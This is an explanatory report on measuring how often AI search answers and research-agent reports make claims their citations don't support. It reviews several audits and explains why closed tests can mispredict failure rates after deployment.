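Most of the tests so far used questions chosen by researchers and models the researchers ran themselves. Measuring how often people get unsupported answers in practice requires sampling what a product shows its users. Outsiders can test a public product with their own questions, but only the company knows what everyone else asks. So nobody has a single rate for AI answers in general, and published rates range from a few percent to more than half.

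### An audit of Google's AI Overviews

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, three researchers at Washington University in St. Louis used software to submit 55,393 searches to Google between March 13 and April 21, 2026, all taken from those Google listed as trending in the United States. The software opened a fresh browser for each search so that search history wouldn't affect the results. Google showed an overview for 7,583 of the searches (13.7%). It showed one for 64.7% of the searches phrased as questions and 9.5% of the rest.

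A judge model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, then split the overviews into claims and compared each claim with the text of all the pages that the overview cited. The researchers dropped 92 overviews that contained no claims or cited only social media. The other 7,491 contained 98,020 claims:

| Verdict | Claims | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear support | 82,933 | 84.6% | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for the screenplay of *Sinners* |
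| Support in vaguer terms | 4,271 | 4.4% | The 2026 Oscars would end at about 10:30 p.m. |
| Cited pages disagree | 1,367 | 1.4% | *Good Grief* is a 2024 film (another cited page gives 2023) |
| A cited page contradicts it | 2,609 | 2.7% | Artemis II orbits the Moon (the page describes a loop around it) |
| No cited page mentions it | 6,840 | 7.0% | The ticket site AXS sells tickets for the Coachella festival |

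The last three rows add up to 11.0% unsupported claims. The most common failure is also the most tedious for a reader to detect. To confirm that no source mentions AXS, a reader has to check every cited page, and the median overview cited eight, whereas a single page is enough to reveal a contradiction.

### How far to trust the 11%

Two people rechecked 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 of each kind, and agreed with 98. They confirmed all 60 rejections, so false alarms seem rare. It is less clear how thoroughly they looked for support the judge missed, because they worked from the pages it had matched to each claim. The judge was instructed to match no pages when it found no mention of the claim.

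The judge was too generous in both mistakes. One was among the 20 checked claims labeled "clear support", a label that covers 85% of all claims in the audit. If 5% of the claims with that label had no support, the unsupported share would rise from 11% to about 15%. The correct label may only have been "vaguer terms", which would leave the share at 11%. But 20 claims are too few to rule out a much larger error, so the real rate could well be higher than 11%.

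The splitting step also missed some claims. In 100 overviews that the annotators checked, the judge extracted 1,379 claims. Only 24 of these were faulty, but the judge left out 273 facts. It therefore gave no verdict on about one fact in six.

Other problems probably made the rate too high. The researchers did not read pages on YouTube, Facebook, Reddit and similar sites, which made up about 14% of the citations. Of the 9,449 claims that the judge marked as contradicted or not mentioned, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If the unread pages supported all 5,658 claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

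That assumption is too generous even under the audit's own rules, which count a claim as unsupported when one cited page supports it and another contradicts it. An unread video could therefore change the result only for claims that no page mentioned. Counting all of those as supported, and the contradicted ones as unsupported, gives about 6.7%.

For weather searches, the cited page had often changed by the time the software read it, hours or days later, so a correct temperature could be counted as unsupported. Mostly for this reason, only 48.2% of the claims in the Climate category had support. The category has just 128 overviews, and if they were of average length, leaving them out would lower the overall rate of unsupported claims only to about 10.3%.

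The choice of searches probably affects what the 11% means more than any of this does. More than half of the overviews were about sports or entertainment, and 74 (1%) were about health. Trending searches are also a poor sample of everyday questions.

### Source quality and support

The audit's summary describes source quality and support as "largely independent". If so, citing better sites would not by itself produce better-supported answers. The researchers measured quality with a published website credibility score that gives Reuters 1.0 and Facebook about 0.41. The pages that the overviews cited averaged 0.73, compared with 0.61 for all the links on the first page of search results. However, the first three links scored slightly higher than the cited pages.

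An answer can cite good sources and still lack support, since a model can misreport Reuters as easily as a fan page. The paper doesn't give a correlation between source quality and support, but its figures by category suggest some connection. The five best-supported categories (health, politics, science, business and hobbies) all had above-average source scores. Technology, shopping, and jobs and education were among the worst supported, and their source scores were below average. Searches for live information explain part of this pattern, and the credibility score covers only 60% of the cited pages, so these figures don't settle whether quality and support are related.

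### Eleven percent of claims, 58% of overviews

An overview contained about 13 claims on average. With an 89% chance of support for each claim and independent errors, as in the earlier calculation for FACTS, the share of fully supported overviews would be:

0.89¹³ ≈ 0.22

The 22% is only an illustration, because real errors tend to cluster. If a cited weather page has changed, every temperature in the overview may be unsupported, while a summary of last night's match has no errors. Clustering leaves more overviews with no unsupported claims. At the extreme, if all overviews were the same length, 11% of them could contain all the unsupported claims and the other 89% would have none.

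The measured share lies between the two. The judge found support for every claim in 3,141 of the 7,491 overviews (41.9%). Variation in length probably also raises the share, because short overviews have fewer claims that could lack support. From the same data, a newspaper could accurately report either that 89% of the claims had support or that 58% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. Only 205 overviews (2.7%) had support for fewer than half of their claims.

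### Research agents

Research agents, which companies often sell under the name "deep research", run many searches and write a long report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, checked such reports from 14 models. They work at the accounting firm PwC and built the agents themselves, so their results describe the models with a search tool, not the finished products that OpenAI, Anthropic or Google sell. For each pairing of a claim with a citation, they checked whether the link opened, whether the page was on the right topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are some of the results:

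| Model | Link opened | Page on topic | Page supported the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

More than nine in ten of the pages GPT-5.4 cited were on topic, but fewer than half supported the claim. A reader who only checks that a cited page exists and covers the right subject therefore learns very little about whether it supports the claim.

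But the scoring rules were strict. When a citation came at the end of several sentences, the software applied it to all of them, although it may belong only to the last. The software also judged each citation separately, so if a sentence takes one fact from each of two pages, both citations can fail. ALCE would join the pages and pass the sentence. Some of the failures are therefore untidy citations rather than invented facts.

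The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions the paper describes. No whole number of questions out of 130 gives a success rate of 83.3%, 93.3% or 96.7%, but all the published success rates fit 30 questions per model.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how much the agents could search. As the limit rose from 2 tool calls to 150, the share of citations that supported their claim fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. They attribute the drop to models losing track of which fact came from which page as the material accumulates. This is plausible, but agents that read more may also write sentences that combine more pages, which the one-citation rule would penalise. The paper doesn't separate these two effects.

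Another group's results fall in a similar range. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit called DeepTRACE, in which the citation accuracy of research systems ranged from 40% to 80%.

### Addresses that never existed

Some citations have no page to check. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* examined about 23,300 web addresses that ten models and agents from 2024 and 2025 cited in answers to research questions. If an address did not load, the researchers looked it up in the Wayback Machine, a public archive of old web pages. They classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and fabricated if it did not.

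By this measure, the share of fabricated addresses ranged from 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search to 13.3% for Google's research agent, which is based on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The two research agents had a combined rate of 10.7%, compared with 4.8% for the eight models that only searched and answered. This difference mostly reflects Google's agent rather than research agents in general, because Google's agent supplied almost three-quarters of the two agents' addresses. OpenAI's agent had a rate of 3.5%, lower than most of the eight simpler systems.

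The method can err in both directions, although the researchers call their rates lower bounds. The archive has no copy of many real pages, and a real page that disappeared before anyone archived it looks invented. Some websites return a working page for any address, so an invented address can look real.

The share of dead links also varied by subject. A second test covered 168,021 links from GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In answers about business, 5.4% of the links failed to load, compared with 11.4% in theology. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, 17.4% of the links in health and medicine failed.

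Fabricated addresses are the easiest of these problems to fix, because a program can detect them without reading anything. When the researchers gave the same three models a tool for checking links, the share of dead links in the final answers fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A much smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing addresses that the tool had flagged. A link checker can't help with the larger problem that Onweller and colleagues found, which is pages that exist but don't support the claim.

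### Chatbots and the news

In March 2025 the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University published a test of eight AI search tools. Its researchers gave each tool excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Few people ask a chatbot to find the source of a quotation, so this figure does not estimate how often ordinary answers lack support.

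*News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a later study by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, used more natural questions. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated about 3,000 answers about the news from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers, and at least one significant problem of any kind in 45%. Both figures count whole answers, so they are more comparable to the 58% of AI Overviews than to the 11% of claims.

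### Why the published rates differ

| Study | What it tested | Questions | Unit | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Measuring Google AI Overviews* | Google AI Overviews | Trending searches | Claim | All cited pages except social media | 11.0% unsupported |
| The same audit | Google AI Overviews | Trending searches | Overview | All cited pages except social media | 58.1% with an unsupported claim |
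| Agnoli and colleagues | Google AI Overviews | Health questions | Cited statement | Pages cited for that statement | 52.9% unsupported, or about 43% after correction |
| Onweller and colleagues | Agents built on 11 commercial models | Two research benchmarks | Claim and citation pair | The one cited page | 23% to 61% unsupported |
| *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* | Ten search models and agents | Research benchmark | Web address | Live web and archive | 3% to 13% fabricated |

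The first and third studies tested the same product about five months apart and found very different rates. The gap is wider for health questions alone. In the Washington University audit, health claims had the best support of any category, with 5.2% unsupported.

The questions explain some of this. A trending health search is often a few words about something in the news, while the medical audit used long, realistic questions for a doctor. The evidence rule also matters, because the Washington University judge accepted a claim if any cited page supported it, while the medical audit looked only at the pages cited for that statement. The Velmar Bridge answer, which gives the right length but cites the wrong passage, would get credit for the length in the first audit but not in the second. The judges also differed, and Google may have changed the product between the audits. Nobody has run both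 methods on the same overviews, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes.

Evaluators also have to decide how to count statements whose cited pages they can't read and claims that have no citation. The medical audit left both out of its 52.9%. Using the same counts, treating every statement with an unreadable page as supported would give 44%. Treating those statements as unsupported, along with every uncited factual statement, would give 71%. Each figure is defensible, depending on the question. An evaluator can ignore uncited claims when checking whether citations support the statements they accompany, but has to count them when measuring how much of an answer a reader could verify.

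Uncited claims get little attention in tests of research agents. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes one benchmark, ReportBench, that checks cited statements against their sources and uncited ones against the web. According to the survey, no benchmark yet checks the whole chain from claim to citation to passage to the source's reliability.

### What developers publish

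A company doesn't have to guess what its users ask. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart that compares two GPT-5 models with their predecessors, gives error rates for real use:

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with a major incorrect claim | Correct claims per response |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 4.8% | 7.2 |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 11.6% | 5.9 |
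| o3 | 12.7% | 22.0% | 7.7 |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 20.6% | 6.8 |

These figures come closer to an overall rate than anything an outsider could produce, but they measure truth and not support.

The chart also shows how much the unit matters. o3's responses contained almost nine claims on average. If errors were independent across claims, about 70% of responses would contain at least one, but the chart gives 22.0%. Part of the difference is that the figure for responses counts only major errors, and the rest is presumably because errors cluster in a few responses.

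OpenAI's more recent tests, described in *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), use three sets of harder prompts: ChatGPT conversations that involve many facts, conversations that users of earlier models had flagged for factual errors, and difficult medical, legal and financial questions. A judge model with web access checked new answers to these prompts for errors. GPT-5.6 Sol made roughly 60% fewer errors than GPT-5.5 Instant on all three sets. OpenAI warns that the values "do not reflect production prevalence".

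In a separate announcement, OpenAI reports that on medical, legal and financial prompts, responses with at least one factual error were 68% less common with GPT-5.6 Sol. This relative fall is good evidence of improvement on those prompts, but users can't tell from it how many responses still contain errors, since a drop from 50% to 16% and one from 5% to 1.6% are both falls of 68%.

### Why complaints give no overall rate

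A set of flagged answers is useful for finding failures, but its error rate depends on what users notice and bother to report. Suppose a product gives 10,000 answers and users mistakenly flag one in every thousand correct ones. Two quite different products could then produce almost the same complaints:

| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 100 (1%) | 500 (5%) |
| Share of wrong answers that users flag | 10% | 2% |
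| Wrong answers flagged | 10 | 10 |
| Correct answers flagged | About 10 | About 10 |
| Share of flagged answers that are wrong | About 50% | About 50% |

Product B is wrong five times as often, but the company can't tell that from the flagged answers. To calculate the overall error rate from them, it would need to know how often users flag wrong answers and how often they flag correct ones. It can learn that only by checking a random sample of all answers, most of which nobody flagged.

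User complaints probably undercount unsupported claims more than they undercount plain mistakes. A user may recognize a wrong date from their own knowledge, but they have to open a citation to see that it doesn't support a claim, and few people do.

Flagged conversations can also make a new model look better than it is. An earlier model went wrong in these conversations, but some of its errors were due to chance, and the same model might not repeat them if it answered again. A newer model with the same underlying error rate could therefore appear better than the answers users had complained about. OpenAI's comparison avoids most of this bias if both models generated new answers to the prompts.

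Perplexity, which sells an AI search engine, built a public benchmark called *DRACO* (Zhong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) from a similar sample. The team began with 1,000 English requests to the company's research agent from September and October 2025. They chose requests where the user had given the previous response a thumbs-down or reacted badly to it. A model then removed personal details and made the requests more demanding. For example, a question about executive pay at Google might become a comparison of Google, Meta and Apple. Further filtering left 100 tasks. An expert had to revise any task on which Perplexity's own agent scored above 90%.

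Perplexity's agent still came first, ahead of Google's and OpenAI's research agents and Claude with a search tool. It scored 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro as the judge, 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 50.4% with GPT-5.2. The top two places were the same with all three judges, and Zhong and colleagues describe the ranking as stable. Lower down, however, OpenAI's o3 agent beat Claude Opus 4.5 by five points with Gemini as the judge and lost to it by nine with Claude Sonnet.

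These scores don't measure how often claims are unsupported. Each task has about 39 criteria, and half of them check whether the report states particular facts that experts expected. The citation criteria mostly check whether the report cites primary sources, such as a company's official filings. A report could lose many points for omissions even if its sources supported everything it said. DRACO is a good source of hard, realistic tasks, but its requests were chosen and rewritten in ways that make them less like ordinary use.

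### Settings with little public data

The largest gap in the evidence concerns assistants that answer from a company's private files. Outsiders can't read the files, and the companies have little reason to publish their assistants' mistakes. Onweller and colleagues left such systems out of their test. RetailBridge imitates this setting with simulated records, which are probably tidier than a real company's old drafts and half-updated spreadsheets.

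Long conversations are almost as poorly covered. The Washington University researchers started every search in a fresh browser, and each DRACO task is a single request. In a real conversation, a user may paste in a contract, ask ten questions about it and then add a revised version. A judge then has to work out which version the model should have used before deciding whether a claim has support. Errors could also build up if the model treats its own earlier mistakes as though they came from the contract.

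There is also little evidence for languages other than English. The Washington University audit covers only what Google showed to a computer in Virginia, and DRACO is entirely in English. The broadcasters' test covered 14 languages, but only news questions. Signed-in users may also see different answers from those shown in a fresh browser, because some products use a person's location or earlier searches. No outside audit here measured that effect.

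## Can a closed test predict how a deployed system will behave?

A closed test can predict a deployed system's failure rate only if it covers the requests users make and the steps the system takes to answer them. Most tests leave out some of both, and usually give the model a clear question and the right documents. In a product, a search step has to find the documents, and several models may handle the text before the user sees it. Pages change, and users ask questions in their own words, often over several messages.

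### Finding the right page

*BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pairs 830 BrowseComp questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web pages. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with a standard keyword search and 70.1% with a search model that compares meanings. The questions, pages and answering model stayed the same, so the 14-point difference came from the search. A test that supplies the right pages to the model would not measure this effect.

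A model can also get a good support score after a poor search. *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* had a small model write cited reports, once from the relevant papers and once from papers its own search had found. With the longest extracts, about 58% of its cited claims had support either way. But it cited 60% of the relevant papers when it was given them and only 40% when it had to search.

### Users' own words

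Students rarely phrase questions the way a question generator does. *Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compared two sets of questions for a chatbot at a Warsaw university faculty. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote one set from the faculty's documents, and 89 students supplied the other in a survey. Typical student questions were "Timetable?" and "Session end date?"

| | Model-written questions | Students' questions |
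|---|---|---|
| Number | 1,851 | 322 |
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| No single page in the collection to answer from | 0% | 49% |
| Right page in top five, search by meaning | 84.9% | 54.5% |
| Right page in top five, search by meaning and keywords | 89.6% | 52.7% |

The last two rows cover only the 165 student questions that had a matching page. Even 54.5% overstates how well the search worked. A program that always returned the five most requested pages would score the same, because a quarter of these questions were about the academic calendar. The students may have written less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, so the gap in length could be smaller in real use.

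*Out of Style* (2025) tested the effect of wording more directly. On MS MARCO, a set of search questions, less formal wording reduced the share of relevant passages in the top five results by about 40%. On another set, changes in wording lowered performance by 22.5% with search and 10.8% without it. When a system uses search, unusual wording can cause failures in finding passages as well as in answering the question.

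### Long conversations and changing pages

A tenant may ask about a notice period and then write, "What if I leave early?" The search step has to treat the second message as a question about the lease. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) spread benchmark questions over several messages and found that RAG systems became less accurate and less consistent. Some did worse as soon as the question was split into a series of clues. Others found the evidence but failed to use it in later turns. At least one model kept nearly all of its single-message performance, and for some search methods, combining the messages into one question removed the loss.

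Web pages add variation unrelated to the model. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) warns that the same query can return different extracts, rankings and websites on different days. Pages change, and so does the search company's software. Two runs of the same assistant can therefore get different scores.

### Which step introduces the error

Research agents often divide their work among several models. One summarises web pages, another writes notes from the summaries, and an "orchestrator" assembles the final report. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) traced errors through three open-source systems of this kind, using 20 research tasks.

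They compared what each model wrote with what that model had received. A sentence could fail in four ways:

- The input did not support it.
- It relied on input that had no citation.
- It had no citation of its own.
- Its citations did not cover everything it had drawn on.

GPT-5 mini judged roughly 200 sentences or extracts for most steps. On 50 sentences that people also labelled, it chose the same label 76% of the time. The researchers then traced each faulty sentence in the final reports back to where the error began.

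| System and step | Output with a mistake | Share of final-report errors that began here |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Q: extracting text from one page | 3.8% | 0% |
| AI-Q: summarising search results | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| AI-Q: writing notes | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q: orchestrator | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| MS-Agent: summarising one page | 0.9% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: writing notes | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent: writing chapters | 61.6% | 47.4% |
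| MS-Agent: orchestrator | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| TrajectoryKit: summarising one page | 14.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: writing notes | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit: orchestrator | 92.5% | 100% |

MS-Agent would have scored very well on a closed test with one document per question, since 99.1% of its single-page summaries were correct. But its final reports had a citation recall of only 28.5%, compared with 58.7% for AI-Q's reports and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit's.

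Many of these failures were faulty citations rather than invented facts. MS-Agent sometimes cited its own notes instead of the web pages they came from, and only about 11% of its final-report errors were claims that the input didn't support. That share was about 31% for AI-Q and 95% for TrajectoryKit, which often attached a made-up statistic to a real source. TrajectoryKit used a much smaller model for every step, which may explain the difference, but nobody has run the three systems with the same models to check.

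The method also tends to attribute errors to late steps in the chain. If the note-writer leaves out a citation and the orchestrator uses the note anyway, the method assigns the error to the orchestrator. The 84.7% is therefore a good guide to where a developer could stop errors, but a weaker guide to where they began.

Hirsch and colleagues tested two fixes to AI-Q on 50 tasks. Telling the orchestrator not to use uncited information raised citation recall from 64.5% to 69.6%. Giving it original extracts instead of notes raised recall to 69.7%. Each average has a standard error of three to four points, so the true gains could be much smaller.

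### From test results to an expected rate

To predict a failure rate, an evaluator can divide requests into kinds and weight each kind by how often users make it. If *w*ₖ is the share of traffic for kind *k* and *f*ₖ is the system's failure rate on it, then:

expected failure rate = *w*₁*f*₁ + *w*₂*f*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*f*ₙ

Suppose 80% of the questions in a closed test are answerable from the documents and 20% are not. An assistant fails on 2% of the answerable questions and 20% of the unanswerable ones, so its overall rate is:

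0.8 × 2% + 0.2 × 20% = 5.6%

If real requests split evenly between the two kinds, the same assistant will fail 11% of the time, because its users ask more of the questions it handles badly.

Now suppose a fifth of the traffic is a kind the test left out, such as questions that depend on earlier messages, and the rest is split evenly between the two tested kinds. The tested kinds contribute 0.4 × 2% + 0.4 × 20%, or 8.8%. The untested fifth could add between 0 and 20 percentage points, so the overall rate could be from 8.8% to 28.8%. Testing more questions of the same two kinds would not narrow this range.

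The formula also assumes that the assistant fails equally often on test questions and real requests of the same kind. In the Warsaw study, search did worse on students' questions even after Kucia and Gawlik allowed for differences in topic. Sorting requests by topic alone would therefore have made the forecast too optimistic. An evaluator may also need to sort them by wording, conversation length and whether the collection contains an answer.

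### What zero failures can rule out

A test with no failures doesn't prove that the failure rate is zero. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the result still allows at 95% confidence:

highest plausible rate = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If a model gives no bad answers in 100 test trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of bad answers is about 3%. The limit is 5.8% with 50 trials and 0.3% with 1,000. An assistant that answers a million questions a month could therefore pass the 100-trial test and still give about 30,000 bad answers a month.

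These limits apply only to requests like those in the test, and they assume that the judge catches every failure. If it catches only half, the true failure rate could still be about 6% after 100 answers with no reported failures. The limits also assume that the trials are independent. A hundred questions about the same ten documents provide less evidence than a hundred questions about different ones, because one confusing document can cause several failures.

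### Getting the ranking right and getting the rate right

A test with unusually easy questions could correctly identify the better of two assistants but underestimate how often each will fail in use. It could therefore help a company choose between them but mislead one deciding whether to release either.

Van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, compared rankings on questions from people with rankings on questions written by GPT-4o. They used four datasets, two of which contained real questions to a software company's internal assistants. They measured agreement with Kendall's τ:

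τ = (pairs of systems in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

Agreement between rankings is scored from −1 (reversed) to 1 (identical). When the systems differed only in their search settings, average agreement was 0.84 on one measure of answer quality and 0.67 on two others. When the systems used different language models, agreement was often low and sometimes negative. GPT-4o wrote questions and was also one of the models compared, so its questions may have suited its own style.

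The experiment compared only four search settings, which form six pairs, so reversing one pair lowers τ from 1 to 0.67. That is too few settings for a precise estimate. But the systems consistently scored worse on people's questions than on synthetic ones, even where the rankings agreed. The synthetic questions could therefore help a developer choose search settings while overstating how well every setting performs.

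In the Warsaw results, adding keywords to the search gave the best score on the model-written questions but a slightly lower score than search by meaning alone on the students' questions. Kucia and Gawlik describe this as a reversed ranking, but on the students' 165 questions the combined search found 87 right pages and search by meaning alone found 90. That difference is weak evidence of a reversal, though the data do show that the combined search lost its clear advantage, even though it took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6.

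Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *The Coverage Illusion*, found that synthetic queries exaggerated how much the Danish National Encyclopedia would gain from a slower search method. In this method, a model drafts a hypothetical answer and then searches for text like it. On one set of synthetic queries, it found sources for 32.9 percentage points more of the queries than ordinary search did. On 1,000 real queries, the gain was 14.2 points, from 72.2% to 86.4%. These figures count whether the search returned any sources, and some of those sources may not have contained the answer.

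Synthetic company files have had less checking of this kind. In *WINSYN*, Sutradhar, Krishnaswamy and colleagues (2026) built four sets of workplace emails with 100 questions in total. Each set simulates a months-long project involving more than 20 employees. They tested two search agents, ReAct and Onyx, both running GPT-5.4. Average support scores were between 0.88 and 0.93, but completeness was only 0.41 to 0.67. Most claims were supported, but the answers left out much of what the questions required.

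ReAct had the higher combined score on all four sets, but the judge's separate overall rating put Onyx ahead on one of them, so the order depends partly on how the researchers weighted the scores. They did not measure how closely their emails resemble real company mail or compare the rankings with results on real files. Every question has an answer in the emails, so the test can't show how often either agent would answer when it should decline.

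A test that uses real conversations can rank models moderately well and still be wrong about how often they misbehave. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, took about 100,000 public ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024 and had newer OpenAI models write a new final reply to each. They then compared the rates of various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies with the rates in current use. The average rank correlation between models was 0.57. The predicted rates were off by a factor of about three on average, and by far more when the model used tools. With a threefold error, a forecast of 5% could mean a true rate of 1.7% or 15%. Most of the misbehaviour studied was not a grounding failure, so the error may be larger or smaller for unsupported claims.

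### When a test cannot settle the decision

Mansouri and Arai (2026), in *Deployment-complete benchmarking*, give a formal account of what a test can decide. Let *E*(*s*) be the test results of a system *s*, and let *D*(*s*) be the right decision about it, such as whether to release it. The test settles the decision only if some rule *φ* gives the right answer from the results alone:

*D*(*s*) = *φ*(*E*(*s*)) for every system *s* under consideration

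Suppose two systems have identical test results but call for different decisions. Any rule that uses only those results must treat the systems alike, so it will be wrong about one of them. Averages, confidence intervals and other statistics calculated from the results don't help, because they will also be identical. The evaluator needs new evidence or a justified assumption that rules out one of the systems.

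In the earlier example, suppose assistants A and B both fail on 2% of answerable questions and 20% of unanswerable ones. On the untested fifth of the traffic, A fails 5% of the time and B fails 60%. Their overall failure rates are 9.8% and 20.8%. A company that will accept a failure rate of at most 12% should release A and reject B, but their test results are the same.

Taken strictly, the argument could count against almost any test, since we can usually imagine two such systems. In practice, whether the missing evidence matters depends on the failure rate a company will accept. A company that would accept 30% could release either assistant, because the rate can't exceed 28.8%, while one with a limit of 8% should reject both. The missing evidence matters only when the limit falls between 8.8% and 28.8%, so it helps to set the limit before deciding what else to test.

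Mansouri and Arai's examples come from toxicology, materials science and image recognition. In one, they used the results of seven laboratory tests to predict an eighth. When they made immediate decisions only in clear cases and looked up the eighth result for the others, wrong decisions fell from 1.19% of compounds to 0.027%. But only 0.66% of compounds were clear cases, so nearly all of the improvement came from looking up the missing result. Obtaining missing evidence can be expensive when it consists of hand-labelled answers.

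### Why developers still need closed tests

A live test is hard to repeat. *TimeWarp* (2026) points out that a website update can make the reference answer wrong and that websites increasingly block automated visitors. If an assistant's score falls between March and June, a developer can't easily tell whether the assistant or the web changed. With a fixed collection, the developer can run both versions of the assistant on the same pages.

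Fixed documents also let researchers change one thing at a time. Chen and colleagues could measure the effect of search on GPT-5's accuracy only because they could change the search and keep everything else the same. Live product traffic seldom allows such a comparison, because users, questions and pages all vary together.

A test doesn't need to resemble real traffic to find a fault. If an assistant invents a drug allergy in a synthetic patient record, the developer learns that it can make this mistake and can work on it before any patient is at risk. A closed test can include hundreds of such records, while a random sample of ordinary requests might contain none. However, the test can't measure how often the mistake occurs in use.

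### Adding real requests

Kucia and Gawlik recommend collecting 50 to 100 questions before release from the people who will use the system. That is enough to reveal an obvious mismatch, such as half the questions having no answer in the collection. It gives only a rough estimate of how much of the traffic each kind of question makes up, since with 100 questions a measured share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

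Companies with an existing product can test a new model by replaying old conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. OpenAI keeps a real conversation up to a user's message, has the unreleased model write the next reply, and counts various kinds of misbehaviour. After release, it compares the forecast from these counts with what happened.

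The researchers checked how often the replay correctly predicted whether a kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common, counting only kinds whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. For disallowed content, such as violence or hate, it was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for a test made of deliberately difficult prompts. Across all the kinds they tracked, including those the difficult prompts did not cover, it was right 84% of the time. But across all the kinds tracked for GPT-5.4, the replay did not clearly beat the assumption that rates would stay the same as for the previous model. Its worst forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the replay setup and the live product, rather than from changes in what users asked. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate the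 replies, a problem they say they have since addressed. They also warn that tools are hard to simulate when their results depend on information outside the conversation, which is a reason for a grounding test to save both the conversation and the pages the system retrieved.

The study also left out conversations with attached files and those from business accounts. People are most likely to ask about their own documents in these conversations, so a company would have to check separately whether replay can forecast grounding failures there.

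After release, the company can estimate the missing parts of the projection formula:

1. Save a random sample of requests, with the earlier messages, the passages the model received and its answers.
2. Sort the requests into kinds and calculate each kind's share of the traffic.
3. Have people check the claims against the saved passages, and search the collection for evidence that the system missed.
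4. Label extra examples of rare or high-risk kinds, but weight the results by each kind's true share.

Suppose reviewers label 200 requests from the untested fifth and find 20 failures. That is a failure rate of about 10%, with a margin of error of four points. Because these requests are a fifth of the total, they add about two points to the 8.8 from the tested kinds, so the overall estimate is 10.8%. If the other rates are accurate, the plausible range for the overall rate shrinks from 20 points to less than two.

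The company has to repeat this because traffic changes. Williams and colleagues found that misbehaviour rates typically varied more while a single model was in use than from one model to the next. The labelled failures can also improve the closed test. If an assistant confuses two versions of a customer's contract, a developer can invent two contracts that are easy to confuse in the same way and test every later version of the assistant on them.
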